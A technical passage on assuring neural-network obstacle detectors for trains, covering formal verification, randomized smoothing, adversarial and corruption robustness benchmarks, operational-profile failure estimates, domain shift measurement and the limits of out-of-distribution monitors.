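Linear bound propagation avoids some of this error by keeping track of how each quantity depends on the pixels. The input to the second ReLU now lies between $-0.2$ and 0.6. Over that range, the ReLU's output never rises above a straight line:

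$$h_2 \leq 0.75\,(x_1-x_2)+0.15$$

The first ReLU always receives a positive number, so $h_1$ is simply $x_1+x_2$. Substituting both into the score gives

$$y \;\geq\; 0.25\,x_1+1.75\,x_2-0.35$$

This is smallest when $x_1$ is 0.4 and $x_2$ is 0.2, where it equals 0.1. The score stays positive, and the proof succeeds.

An exact solver goes further by treating separately the cases where a ReLU is on (it passes its input through) and off (it outputs zero). In each case the network is a linear formula. If the second ReLU is on, $y$ equals $2x_2-0.2$, which is at least 0.2. If it is off, $y$ equals $x_1+x_2-0.2$, which is at least 0.4.

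| Method | Lower limit on the score at $\varepsilon=0.2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.2 | Undecided |
| Linear bounds | 0.1 | Proved |
| Separate cases for the second ReLU | 0.2, which the image (0.8, 0.2) reaches | Proved |

The toy detector is robust for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.3, but interval bounds can prove this only up to 0.15. Beyond 0.3 there are adversarial examples, such as the image $(0.6,\,0.05)$, which has a score of $-0.1$.

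Exact solving takes a lot of computation because each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to $2^{300}$ cases. The best verifiers therefore use branch and bound. They compute linear bounds first, split a ReLU into its two cases only if the bounds are too loose, and repeat until they find a proof or an adversarial example, or run out of time.

### Proof by adding noise

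Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size because it never looks inside them. Engineers add random noise to an image many times, run the detector on each noisy copy, and take the majority answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

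where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is the share of noisy copies that get the majority answer, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case, the share falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, and this stays above one half as long as $r$ is less than $R$.

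If the detector reports an obstacle in all of 1,000 noisy copies, the true share is at least 99.7% with 95% confidence, by the same rule as for a test without failures. With $\sigma$ at 0.25, $R$ is then about 0.69. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values, so a uniform change of total length 0.69 would alter each value by less than half a step on the 0-to-255 scale. The guarantee also covers larger changes confined to a few pixels.

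The guarantee holds only at a given confidence level, because it is based on sampling. It also applies to the majority vote, not to the original detector, so the train would have to run its detector many times on every image.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of verifiers compete every year on shared problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

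Progress on small networks has been fast. One set of problems concerns 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first published these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 of them, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

The table gives the winner's results on some of the image problems.

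| Network | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, with 138 million parameters | The label survives changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector, 52 by 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor object classifiers | The label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Classifiers trained to be provably robust | The label survives pixel changes of 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
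| Traffic-sign classifiers | The label survives pixel changes of 1 to 15 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size doesn't reliably predict whether a proof will succeed. Tools completed some proofs for VGG-16 but none for the largest traffic-sign classifier, even though VGG-16 has about 80 times as many parameters. That classifier labelled 96% of German test signs correctly, so a network can do well on tests and still have many adversarial examples.

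The object detector is the most similar of these to the train's, but the two are still very different. Its designers replaced the main part of a well-known detector, YOLOv2, with a much smaller network to make verification easier. A full-HD camera image has more than 700 times as many pixels as the detector's input images. The indoor problems cover camera movements such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or 0.00025 degrees of rotation, far less than a camera shakes on a moving train.

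Computing time still limits verification, even for small networks. While preparing the problems about provably robust classifiers, one of the organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties for up to 1,000 seconds each. It left 2,994 undecided, including 14% of the properties for one of the six networks.

An assessor also has to ask whether the verifier is right. The competition's organisers usually don't know the correct answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the network runs on a computer that rounds numbers, and rounding can change the answer when a score is close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues hope the competition will require tools to output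 proofs that a separate program can check.

### Cost and the missing specification

AI has begun to reduce the work that verification takes. Two people at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to build the competition's second-placed tool in two months, and it settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner. The change is larger for ordinary software. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

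These advances make proofs easier to produce, but a pedestrian still has no formal definition. A property such as "this program never reads outside its own memory" already has an exact meaning that a proof checker can use. Easier proofs therefore help the railway with the software around the detector, such as the code that turns a detection into a braking command, because engineers can say exactly what that code must do.

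Local robustness uses a person's judgement in place of the missing definition. Someone judges that one image shows a pedestrian, and the proof extends that judgement to the images within $\varepsilon$ of it. Since $\varepsilon$ is tiny, each judgement covers very little. Images of the same pedestrian one step further to the left usually lie far outside that distance.

Some of the competition's problems use an image generator to cover a wider range of images. In one set, a generator produces images of a car from five numbers, one for the distance to the car and four for the surroundings. The verifier checks whether a second network estimates the distance correctly for every combination of these numbers within small ranges. The property is therefore defined by distance to the car rather than by pixels, which is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know. The best tools proved 8 of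 the 21 properties and refuted 12. In a similar set about an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, nine tools settled all 60 properties and proved 59 of them.

A generator can stand in for the missing specification only if its images resemble real ones. A proof that covers every image it can produce doesn't cover a car in fog if the generator never learned to produce fog. Engineers would need to test how well the generator matches the real world, as they would with any simulator.

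### Robustness under attack

Because proofs are limited to small disturbances, most published robustness figures come from attacks. Researchers search for an adversarial example near each test image and count the images for which the search fails. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, does this with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. An image counts towards a network's robust accuracy if the network labels it correctly and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, cannot change the label by altering each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range.

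The National Academies reported in 2025 that robust accuracy on this benchmark had not risen much above 70%. In April 2026 the leading network, which dates from 2024, had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. With 100 categories instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%.

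These figures are upper limits, since a better attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. The second network on the leaderboard scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10%. A proof gives a lower limit. For CIFAR-10 networks trained to be easy to verify, Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stays correct for changes within 8/255 for only about 35% of images. The two results come from different networks, so weak proofs and weak attacks do not explain the whole difference between them.

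Training a network to resist attacks usually makes it worse at its ordinary task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. Even when the two networks had the same or a closely related architecture, the robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the data and the type of disturbance. Only two robust networks beat their matched network, each by about 0.4 points. For a train that may miss at most 1 in 100 obstacles on ordinary days, even the smallest of these average losses would be more than three times the allowance, although mislabelling a small photograph is a different error from missing an obstacle.

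### Fog, blur and frost

For a railway, bad weather is more relevant than an attacker who can alter individual pixels. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used software to add 15 kinds of corruption to a large set of test photographs. The corruptions included fog, frost, snow and several kinds of blur, each at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a widely used network, mislabelled about 24% of the clean photographs and about 61% of the corrupted ones. RobustBench ranks networks on common corruptions using CIFAR-10-C, a version of this test with smaller images.

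The test was designed to compare networks, so its scores are relative. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, which gives ResNet-50 an overall score of about 77, where AlexNet has 100. A railway can't compare that score with a limit of 1%. The average also gives every corruption and every severity the same weight, regardless of how often it occurs. The five severities are settings in a program, so to use them in a safety case, someone would have to work out which setting corresponds to, say, 200 metres of visibility.

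### From a score to a safety claim

Suppose the train's makers report that their detector is robust to pixel changes of 8/255 on 95% of test images. An assessor would want to know why they chose this disturbance, this distance and this percentage.

Changing pixels independently is a natural way to model an attack. The National Academies note that stickers and similar modifications have also fooled vision systems in the real world, so resistance to attack belongs in the safety case. But weather changes many pixels together. If a cloud makes a scene 10% darker, a pixel with a value of 200 falls by 20 steps, far more than the 8 that $\varepsilon$ allows. Engineers could raise $\varepsilon$ to 20, but they would then have to prove that the detector withstands every pattern of changes up to that size, most of which weather cannot produce. The proof would probably fail because of patterns unrelated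 to clouds.

The toy detector's robustness depends heavily on the kind of disturbance. If each pixel can change independently, the detector is robust only to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. If the whole image darkens by a common factor $s$, the score becomes $0.8s-0.2$, which stays positive until the image has lost three quarters of its brightness. By then the first pixel has changed by 0.45. A single figure for robustness would therefore be misleading, whichever disturbance it was based on.

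The usual distance of 8/255 comes from research on attacks that a person would hardly notice, not from conditions on a railway. For weather, engineers can instead use physical quantities such as brightness, visibility or the area of frost on the lens, with ranges taken from the operational design domain.

To set the percentage, engineers can work backwards from the limit on missed obstacles. Suppose the overall limit is 1%, frost on the lens affects 2% of encounters, and the detector misses 0.6% of obstacles in all other conditions. It can then miss up to about 20% in frost and still meet the limit. If frost affects 10% of encounters, it can miss only 4.6% in frost. Many people would object to a train that misses one person in five whenever the lens is frosty, even if it met the overall limit. Whether each condition needs its own limit is a decision about acceptable risk that cannot be derived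 from the average.

*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), from the University of Waterloo, proposes making this kind of robustness a separate requirement. It argues that AMLAS, an established process for building safety arguments for learned components, doesn't deal sufficiently with changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light. Its proposed extension, AMLAS-r, would require developers to argue before deployment that such changes leave the component's performance "reasonably unaffected". A separate requirement is justified because a detector could meet its target on average and still fail badly in frost.

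The argument then depends on what counts as "reasonably". *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2022) offers one way to set that limit. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it should not affect the component's decision either. Hu, Marsso and colleagues showed altered images to about 2,000 people to find out how much of each alteration people tolerate, and used the results to set limits that a program can check. The limits are therefore based on human judgment, which is independent of the network. Similarly, as Dong and colleagues point out, France requires a new railway system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

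However, human eyesight is a debatable standard for a train. The rule does not require the detector to work in fog too thick for people to see anything, but the train still has to stop in time. People looking at photographs on a screen may also do better or worse than a driver who has watched empty track for three hours.

### Weighting robustness by the operational profile

Dong and colleagues turn many local results into a single failure probability. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and combine them as follows:

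$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,(1-R_i)$$

$R_i$ is the probability that a random input from cell $i$ gets the correct label, $Op_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls into that cell, and $m$ is the number of cells. The formula is a weighted sum, like the one over weather conditions in statistical testing, but its cells are far smaller. It also measures the share of inputs that fail rather than whether any adversarial example exists. A cell in which one input in a million gets the wrong label is not robust in the strict sense, but it adds almost nothing to $\theta$.

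The calculation has four steps. Engineers first choose a cell size smaller than the distance between inputs with different correct labels, so that each cell should have only one correct label. They then estimate $Op_i$ by fitting a smooth probability distribution to operational data, and $R_i$ by running the network on random inputs from each cell. Finally, they add up the results and compute a confidence limit.

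Dong and colleagues first tried this on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, a maker of trains and signalling, in which a network must classify points in a square. The points can stand for traffic lights, where mistaking red for green is the dangerous error. Dong and colleagues divided the square into 62,500 cells, then repeated the exercise with two more sets of points.

| Data | Error on test data | Average failure rate, all cells equal | Failure rate weighted by the profile |
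|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

The weighting accounts for how many points lie in each region. In the Siemens challenge, the weighted rate is higher than the plain average because the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where many of the points lie.

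The difference from the test error is more worrying. The model assumes that the data follow the operational profile. If they do, the test error already directly estimates the failure probability, and it is almost four times the model's estimate for the Siemens challenge and almost ten times its estimate for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the model's lower estimates to the networks' robustness on these simple data sets.

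Another possible cause is how the method treats empty cells, which contain no labelled data. It assumes that the network's majority answer in each empty cell is correct, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method records a failure rate of zero. Suppose that 10% of a train's encounters fall into empty cells and that the network is consistently wrong in a tenth of those. The true miss rate then rises by one percentage point, which is the train's whole allowance, but the estimate doesn't change. The gap between the two figures is largest for the sparse data, where one would expect the most empty cells, and smallest for the dense data. Dong and colleagues concede that the assumption is strong if the network performs very badly in some regions, and they suggest paying people to label more inputs.

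Images need a further approximation, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image to between 8 and 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile from those numbers, and examine only a random sample of cells. They applied this method to two standard image sets, an underwater robot in a simulator, and a real wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Training against attacks lowered the estimated failure probability for the image sets and the underwater robot. For the wheeled robot, the same training reduced a standard measure of detection quality from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that a loss this large can make a component less reliable even if it is more robust.

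They also acknowledge problems with the other assumptions. Developers often collect training data in equal amounts for each category, so the data may not follow the operational profile. The model treats the inputs within a cell as equally likely, but real variations such as changes in light may follow another pattern. It also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which they call hard to justify. For images, it includes only the uncertainty from sampling the cells, not the errors in the estimates of $R_i$ and $Op_i$. They doubt that any other model of this kind achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

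The model's main benefit to a safety case may be that it makes the judgements explicit. A claim that the detector is "robust" hides which disturbance was chosen and how often each input occurs. The formula requires a value for both, and an assessor can challenge each value separately. However, the formula can't supply values for obstacles that nobody thought to include. For images, every cell starts from a picture that someone has already collected, and the estimate covers only a short distance around it.

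## Domain shift: how it is described, measured and detected

The makers of a detector used on trains collect their data on certain lines, in certain months and with certain cameras. In service, the train runs in other months, perhaps on other lines, and after a few years with other cameras. Robustness results cover small disturbances to images the makers already have, not these larger differences.

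### What can change

Statisticians describe the data by the probability of each pair of an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$, which they split into two factors:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

$P(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the correct answer for it.

When the first snow falls, $P(x)$ changes because the images look different, but the correct label for a person stays the same. Researchers call this covariate shift. $P(x)$ can also change without any new kind of image. If the railway adds more night trains, the detector receives night images more often, even though they resemble those in the training data. $P(y\mid x)$ changes if the railway decides that trains should no longer brake for foxes, because the correct answer for the same image of a fox is then different.

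These differences determine what a check on the images can find. Snow alters individual images, so a check may be able to flag them one by one. A change in frequencies shows up only across many images, and a new rule about foxes doesn't show up in the images.

Detection researchers also use the term semantic shift for inputs that contain something outside the categories a model was trained on, such as an airplane shown to a model trained only on cats and dogs. On a railway, an example might be a paraglider who has landed on the track.

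The National Academies trace shift to three practical causes. First, the system may enter a part of its operational design domain that the training data hardly covered. Their example is a robot whose success at grasping objects drops drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changes. Second, the system may have been trained in simulation, which developers often need for rare but dangerous situations because they cannot collect thousands of real images of people in front of moving trains. Third, rare cases may become common. Training reduces the overall error rate partly by accepting more mistakes on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones, so the error rate rises when those rare cases occur more often.

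### The same detector with a different mix of cases

Suppose that 99% of a train's encounters are ordinary and the detector misses 0.3% of them. The other 1% are hard, such as a person half hidden by a signal post at dusk, and it misses 20% of those. If $s$ is the share of hard cases, the overall miss rate is

$$0.003\,(1-s)+0.20\,s$$

When the share of hard cases, $s$, is 1%, the detector's miss rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate. If $s$ rises to 10%, the same detector misses 2.3% and fails its target. It reaches the 1% limit when $s$ is about 3.6%.

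A test that copies the original mix of encounters gives little warning of how the detector will perform if hard cases become more common. Among 2,000 encounters, about 20 would be hard, and the detector would miss about 4 of those and 6 of the others, for a total of 10 misses when the statistical test allows 12. But 4 misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate on hard cases of about 6% to 44%. At 6%, the railway could tolerate hard cases making up about 12% of encounters, and at 44%, only 1.6%. To find out how much shift the detector can tolerate, the team has to test many more hard cases than the operational profile calls for.

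According to the National Academies, domain shift often occurs when medical imaging systems move to a new hospital. A model can become much less useful there even if its error rates for sick and healthy patients stay the same. Suppose it finds 90% of tumours and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. In a hospital where 20% of the patients scanned have a tumour, 69% of the flagged patients have one. Where only 2% have a tumour, 16% of the flagged patients do. A new hospital may also have a different scanner, which changes the images, or different diagnostic criteria, which change the correct answers. A test at the first hospital can't separate these effects, and a change in accuracy at the second doesn't show which of them caused it.

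### Dividing the domain into small parts

Thomas and Conrad divide the operational design domain into small parts to make requirements traceable. These parts also help engineers look for gaps before a system goes into use. For each part, engineers check whether the training data represent it properly and whether the detector performs properly in it. If they have measured the miss rate in each part, they can also calculate the effect of a shift from one part to another, as in the example with hard cases.

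The parts need measurable boundaries, since "bad weather" is too vague to sort images by. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive them for a self-parking car. They list what the car must be able to do, such as detect an obstacle, and the conditions on which each ability depends. They then take a hazard, such as a collision with a pedestrian who was hidden from view, and trace its possible causes through a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to produce it. They link each basic cause to a measurable condition. For example, they divide fog into five bands by visibility, from more than 1,610 metres down to less than 60.

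Simulation results can refine the boundaries. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees, which learn simple if-then rules from safe and unsafe simulated runs of the car. An engineer still has to read the rules. One rule in their paper puts all speeds above about 44 km/h outside the domain, while another, for the same lighting, fog and sun angle, allows speeds above about 57 km/h if rainfall is no more than 1.84 centimetres an hour.

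The number of parts grows quickly as conditions are added. The parking example has two bands for the car's own lighting, five for the light around it, three each for rain, snow and speed, and five for fog, which makes 1,350 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% in each combination would take about 404,000 encounters without a miss. Some combinations hardly ever occur. Engineers can merge others, but they then have to argue that the merged conditions affect the detector in the same way.

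A common compromise is to require only that every pair of conditions occurs somewhere in the data. The parking example has 180 such pairs, far fewer than its 1,350 full combinations. But the requirement is very weak, because one image covers 15 pairs at once. If every combination were possible, 25 well-chosen images would cover all 180 pairs.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, found another weakness while testing a network that marks the pixels belonging to railway track. They trained it on 4,200 images taken from trains and trams, and tested it on 1,000. The data covered 712 of the 714 pairs of conditions on their list, but the list included only sunny, rainy and cloudy weather, not fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score for overlap between the regions it marked and the correct ones fell from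 57.7% to 43.9%. High coverage therefore supports only the claim that each pair of listed conditions occurs at least once in the data. It doesn't show that the list is complete, which depends on the people who wrote it.

### Measuring how far the data have moved

Once the system is in use, engineers can compare the incoming data with the training data. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes a well-known method of the same name for doing this with classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

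1. During development, engineers train the classifier on data whose labels they trust. For each class and each feature, such as brightness, they store the distribution of values.
2. In use, the system collects incoming samples in a buffer until it has enough for a comparison.
3. It sorts the samples by the class that the model assigned to them, since nobody has labelled them, and computes the same distributions.
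4. It calculates a statistical distance between the stored and the new distributions.
5. If the distance is below a threshold, the system continues to rely on the model. If it is slightly above, the system collects more samples. If it is far above, the system switches to an alternative, such as a human operator.

The distances compare cumulative distributions. Let $F_{\text{train}}(v)$ be the share of training images with brightness $v$ or less, and $F_{\text{use}}(v)$ the same share in use. Two of the distances are

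$$D=\max_v\left|F_{\text{train}}(v)-F_{\text{use}}(v)\right|,\qquad W=\int\left|F_{\text{train}}(v)-F_{\text{use}}(v)\right|dv$$

$D$ is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two curves. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the area between them. Suppose five training images have brightness 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and five images in use have 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Then $D$ is 0.4 and $W$ is 20, the amount by which the images have darkened. If the images in use instead have brightness 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, $D$ reaches its maximum of 1 and $W$ rises to 50. Neither number gives the miss rate, which also depends on the detector. A detector with a good infrared camera might cope with the darkness, while another might fail after a shift half as large.

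Aslansefat and colleagues hoped to estimate accuracy from such distances, but in one of their own tests most of the estimates were far too high. They applied a classifier that can only draw straight lines to artificial data whose two classes no straight line can separate. Five of the six distance measures suggested an accuracy between 76% and 99%. The true accuracy averaged 59% and fell to 51%, close to chance, in the worst run. The classifier was wrong on familiar data, and a comparison with the training data isn't designed to reveal such errors. For four more suitable classifiers, the same five measures were off by less than 9 percentage points. Aslansefat and colleagues also note the opposite problem, that some models keep their accuracy despite a shift.

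The original method did not specify the buffer size or the threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) determined both using a driving simulator, where a model classified simulated drivers as safe, moderate or dangerous. They chose the buffer size with a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of a given size. The analysis gave 91 samples, which they raised to 120, or four seconds at 30 frames a second. For the threshold, they started with the distance between misclassified samples and the training data, then raised the threshold step by step to reduce false alarms.

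Samples that the model got wrong were further from the training data than those it got right, with average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances of 0.083 and 0.019. The alarms worked well for the moderate driver but much worse for the dangerous one. Farhad and colleagues also made the test easier by counting a batch of 120 samples as good if the model got 80% right, and as bad only if it got every one wrong. In the earlier example, the train's miss rate would rise from 0.5% to 2.3%, and the experiment gives no evidence that SafeML could detect such a small change.

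Like video, the buffer provides limited evidence for a statistical test because neighbouring frames are so alike. If the correlation between any two frames is 0.5, 120 frames from one scene contain about as much information as two independent ones. A very large buffer has the opposite problem, because with enough data almost any difference becomes significant, including differences that don't affect the detector. At the 5% level, the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance that counts as significant in a standard test is about $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent samples and a large training set, which is 0.12 for 120 samples and 0.012 for 12,000.

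Engineers have nevertheless applied SafeML widely. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists uses in robotics and drone inspection of wind turbine blades, and notes that DIN SPEC 92005, a German industry standard on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML. A small distance can support the claim that the data in use resemble the training data in the measured features, while a large distance is a good reason to investigate.

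### Monitoring failures directly

Because shift doesn't always lead to failure, *Monitor and Recover* (2025) argues for monitoring the safety property itself, which should cause fewer unnecessary alarms. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), for example, the monitor predicts whether a vehicle is about to hit a wall or another vehicle. The paper compares two kinds of statistical guarantee for such predictions. The first holds only if the shift stays within a stated statistical distance of the data used to calibrate the monitor, so relying on it requires knowing in advance how large the shift will be. It also needs more calibration data as that distance grows. The second holds for any shift but is slightly weaker.

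*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses a method based on betting to test whether the error rate has exceeded its limit. In a simple version for the train, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 euro and bets against the claim that the detector misses at most 1% of obstacles. Every detected obstacle multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9, and every miss multiplies it by 10.9. An alarm is raised if the money reaches 20 euros. If the true miss rate is 1%, the money stays the same on average, because $0.99\times0.9+0.01\times10.9=1$. The chance of ever raising an alarm is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Two misses in the first 18 encounters would raise an alarm, because they would bring the money to at least 22 euros.

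This addresses the question that matters for safety and needs few assumptions about the kind of shift. But someone has to find out which obstacles the detector missed, and if the demand is rare, 18 encounters may take years to accumulate.

### A test with three monitors

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to give a warning before anyone knows whether the output is wrong. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested it together with two other checks on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They defined normal approaches by setting limits on the aircraft's position and angles. Only 64% of the 12,212 synthetic images in the original training set fell within these limits. They trained the network on images from within the limits and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways,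 some taken from outside the limits.

One monitor rejected images if the aircraft's position or angles were outside the boundary. Another, the out-of-distribution detector, measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme relative to the training data. The last compared the numbers that the network computes just before its final output with those from correct detections, and rejected images for which they differed. In the table, the first two columns of figures are shares of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them.

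| Monitor | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angles | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties (out-of-distribution) | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Network's internal numbers | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they caught nearly as many errors as the sum of what each caught alone. Together they rejected about half of the network's errors, but also so many correct results that the accepted results were only slightly more reliable than before. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced the share of wrong but accepted images from 20.2% to 12.0%, not far from the 10.5% that the monitors achieved. On this test, the out-of-distribution detector was barely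 better than chance at identifying the network's errors.

The detector rejected images with artificial corruptions much more often. In the heaviest fog, the network was wrong on 29.3% of images, but only 1.2% of all images were both wrong and accepted, because the detector rejected almost everything, including about 94% of the images the network got right. It detected fog well but didn't separate the foggy images the network could handle from those it couldn't. With a medium level of frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of all images but on only about 31% of those the detector rejected, so rejecting images at random would have worked slightly better.

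Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for corruptions that are rare in practice, but conclude that the monitors overall reject too many inputs for use in safety-critical systems. For a railway in a foggy valley, the disruption also depends on what the train does after a rejection. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, which is less disruptive than an emergency stop. A train may need much more than 100 metres to stop, so it would have to slow down earlier.

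### Why a detector misses some kinds of novelty

Many out-of-distribution detectors use the internal features of the network they monitor, which are the numbers into which it condenses each image. According to the National Academies, this can fail because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If new objects differ from known ones along a direction that never varied in the training data, training did not require the network to represent that difference. If $e(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, and an image $x'$ of a new object has $e(x')=e(x)$, then any score calculated from the features is the same for both images, whatever formula is used.

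For the train, this can mean that the detector and the monitor fail together. Suppose a network learned to distinguish people from empty track by looking for upright shapes. A person lying between the rails might then have nearly the same features as empty track, in which case the detector would miss the person and the monitor would raise no alarm.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested whether a standard feature-based method could flag dogs as unfamiliar to a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The method reached 0.537, because the features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks hardly separate cats from dogs.

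Methods based on the network's confidence can fail in a different way, because a network can give low confidence for a familiar image that shows two objects at once and high confidence for an unfamiliar object that shares features with a known class. Li and colleagues tested such methods on 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With each method's threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the confidence-based methods accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

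Such a threshold would be hard to use on a train. At 10 images a second, rejecting 5% of familiar images means 30 false alarms a minute. If 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar and the detector flags 40% of those, only about 1 alarm in 1,250 is genuine. Engineers could require several alarms in a row, but consecutive images are so similar that false alarms will often come in a row too.

Larger models and more diverse training data only partly solve the problem. Larger models learn more features. The National Academies describe training on data that are as diverse as possible as the current approach, but this does not guarantee that the data vary in every way that matters. Li and colleagues estimated how much of the problem remains by training a simple classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the network's features. The classifier was trained on examples of the unfamiliar images,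 an advantage no real detector has. Even with features from the largest model they tested, its AUROC on the most difficult set was more than 0.05 below a perfect score.

Developers can also add a class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It flagged bottles and cans as unfamiliar, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Another approach, training the network to be unsure about a set of unusual images, improved detection on most test sets but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. For a railway, recognising a person in the snow is more useful than reporting the snow as unfamiliar. Similarly, it is more useful for a medical classifier to read scans from another hospital correctly than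 to flag them. Li and colleagues conclude that using an ordinary classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally flawed. Their experiments support this most strongly for new kinds of object, and don't rule out simple checks on brightness or visibility that don't depend on the network's features.

### The choice of unfamiliar inputs

An object detector has to find an object before anything can classify it as unfamiliar. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that the usual test for such systems scores only the objects that the detector reports, which leaves out any image where the detector reports nothing. This excluded up to 59% of the images in one of the test sets. A system could therefore get a good score while overlooking most unknown objects.

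Researchers built a new test of 7,767 images, removed those that contained known objects, and sorted the rest by how much they resembled the training data. For a detector that knows cats, dogs and horses, foxes and zebras count as "near". The researchers counted how many unknown objects the systems found and marked as unknown. On average, the systems did this for about 14% of the near objects. For the most dissimilar objects, the rate was about 3% for some families of methods and 9% for others. The systems more often mistook near objects for known ones, and more often missed distant ones altogether.

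Misclassifying an unknown object and missing it entirely have very different consequences for a train. A train that mistakes a fox for a dog may still brake correctly, since both are obstacles, but it won't brake if it ignores a fallen paraglider. Montoya and colleagues point out that the results depend on how confident the detector must be before it reports an object. A lower threshold would let it find more unknown objects, but would probably also cause more unjustified braking.

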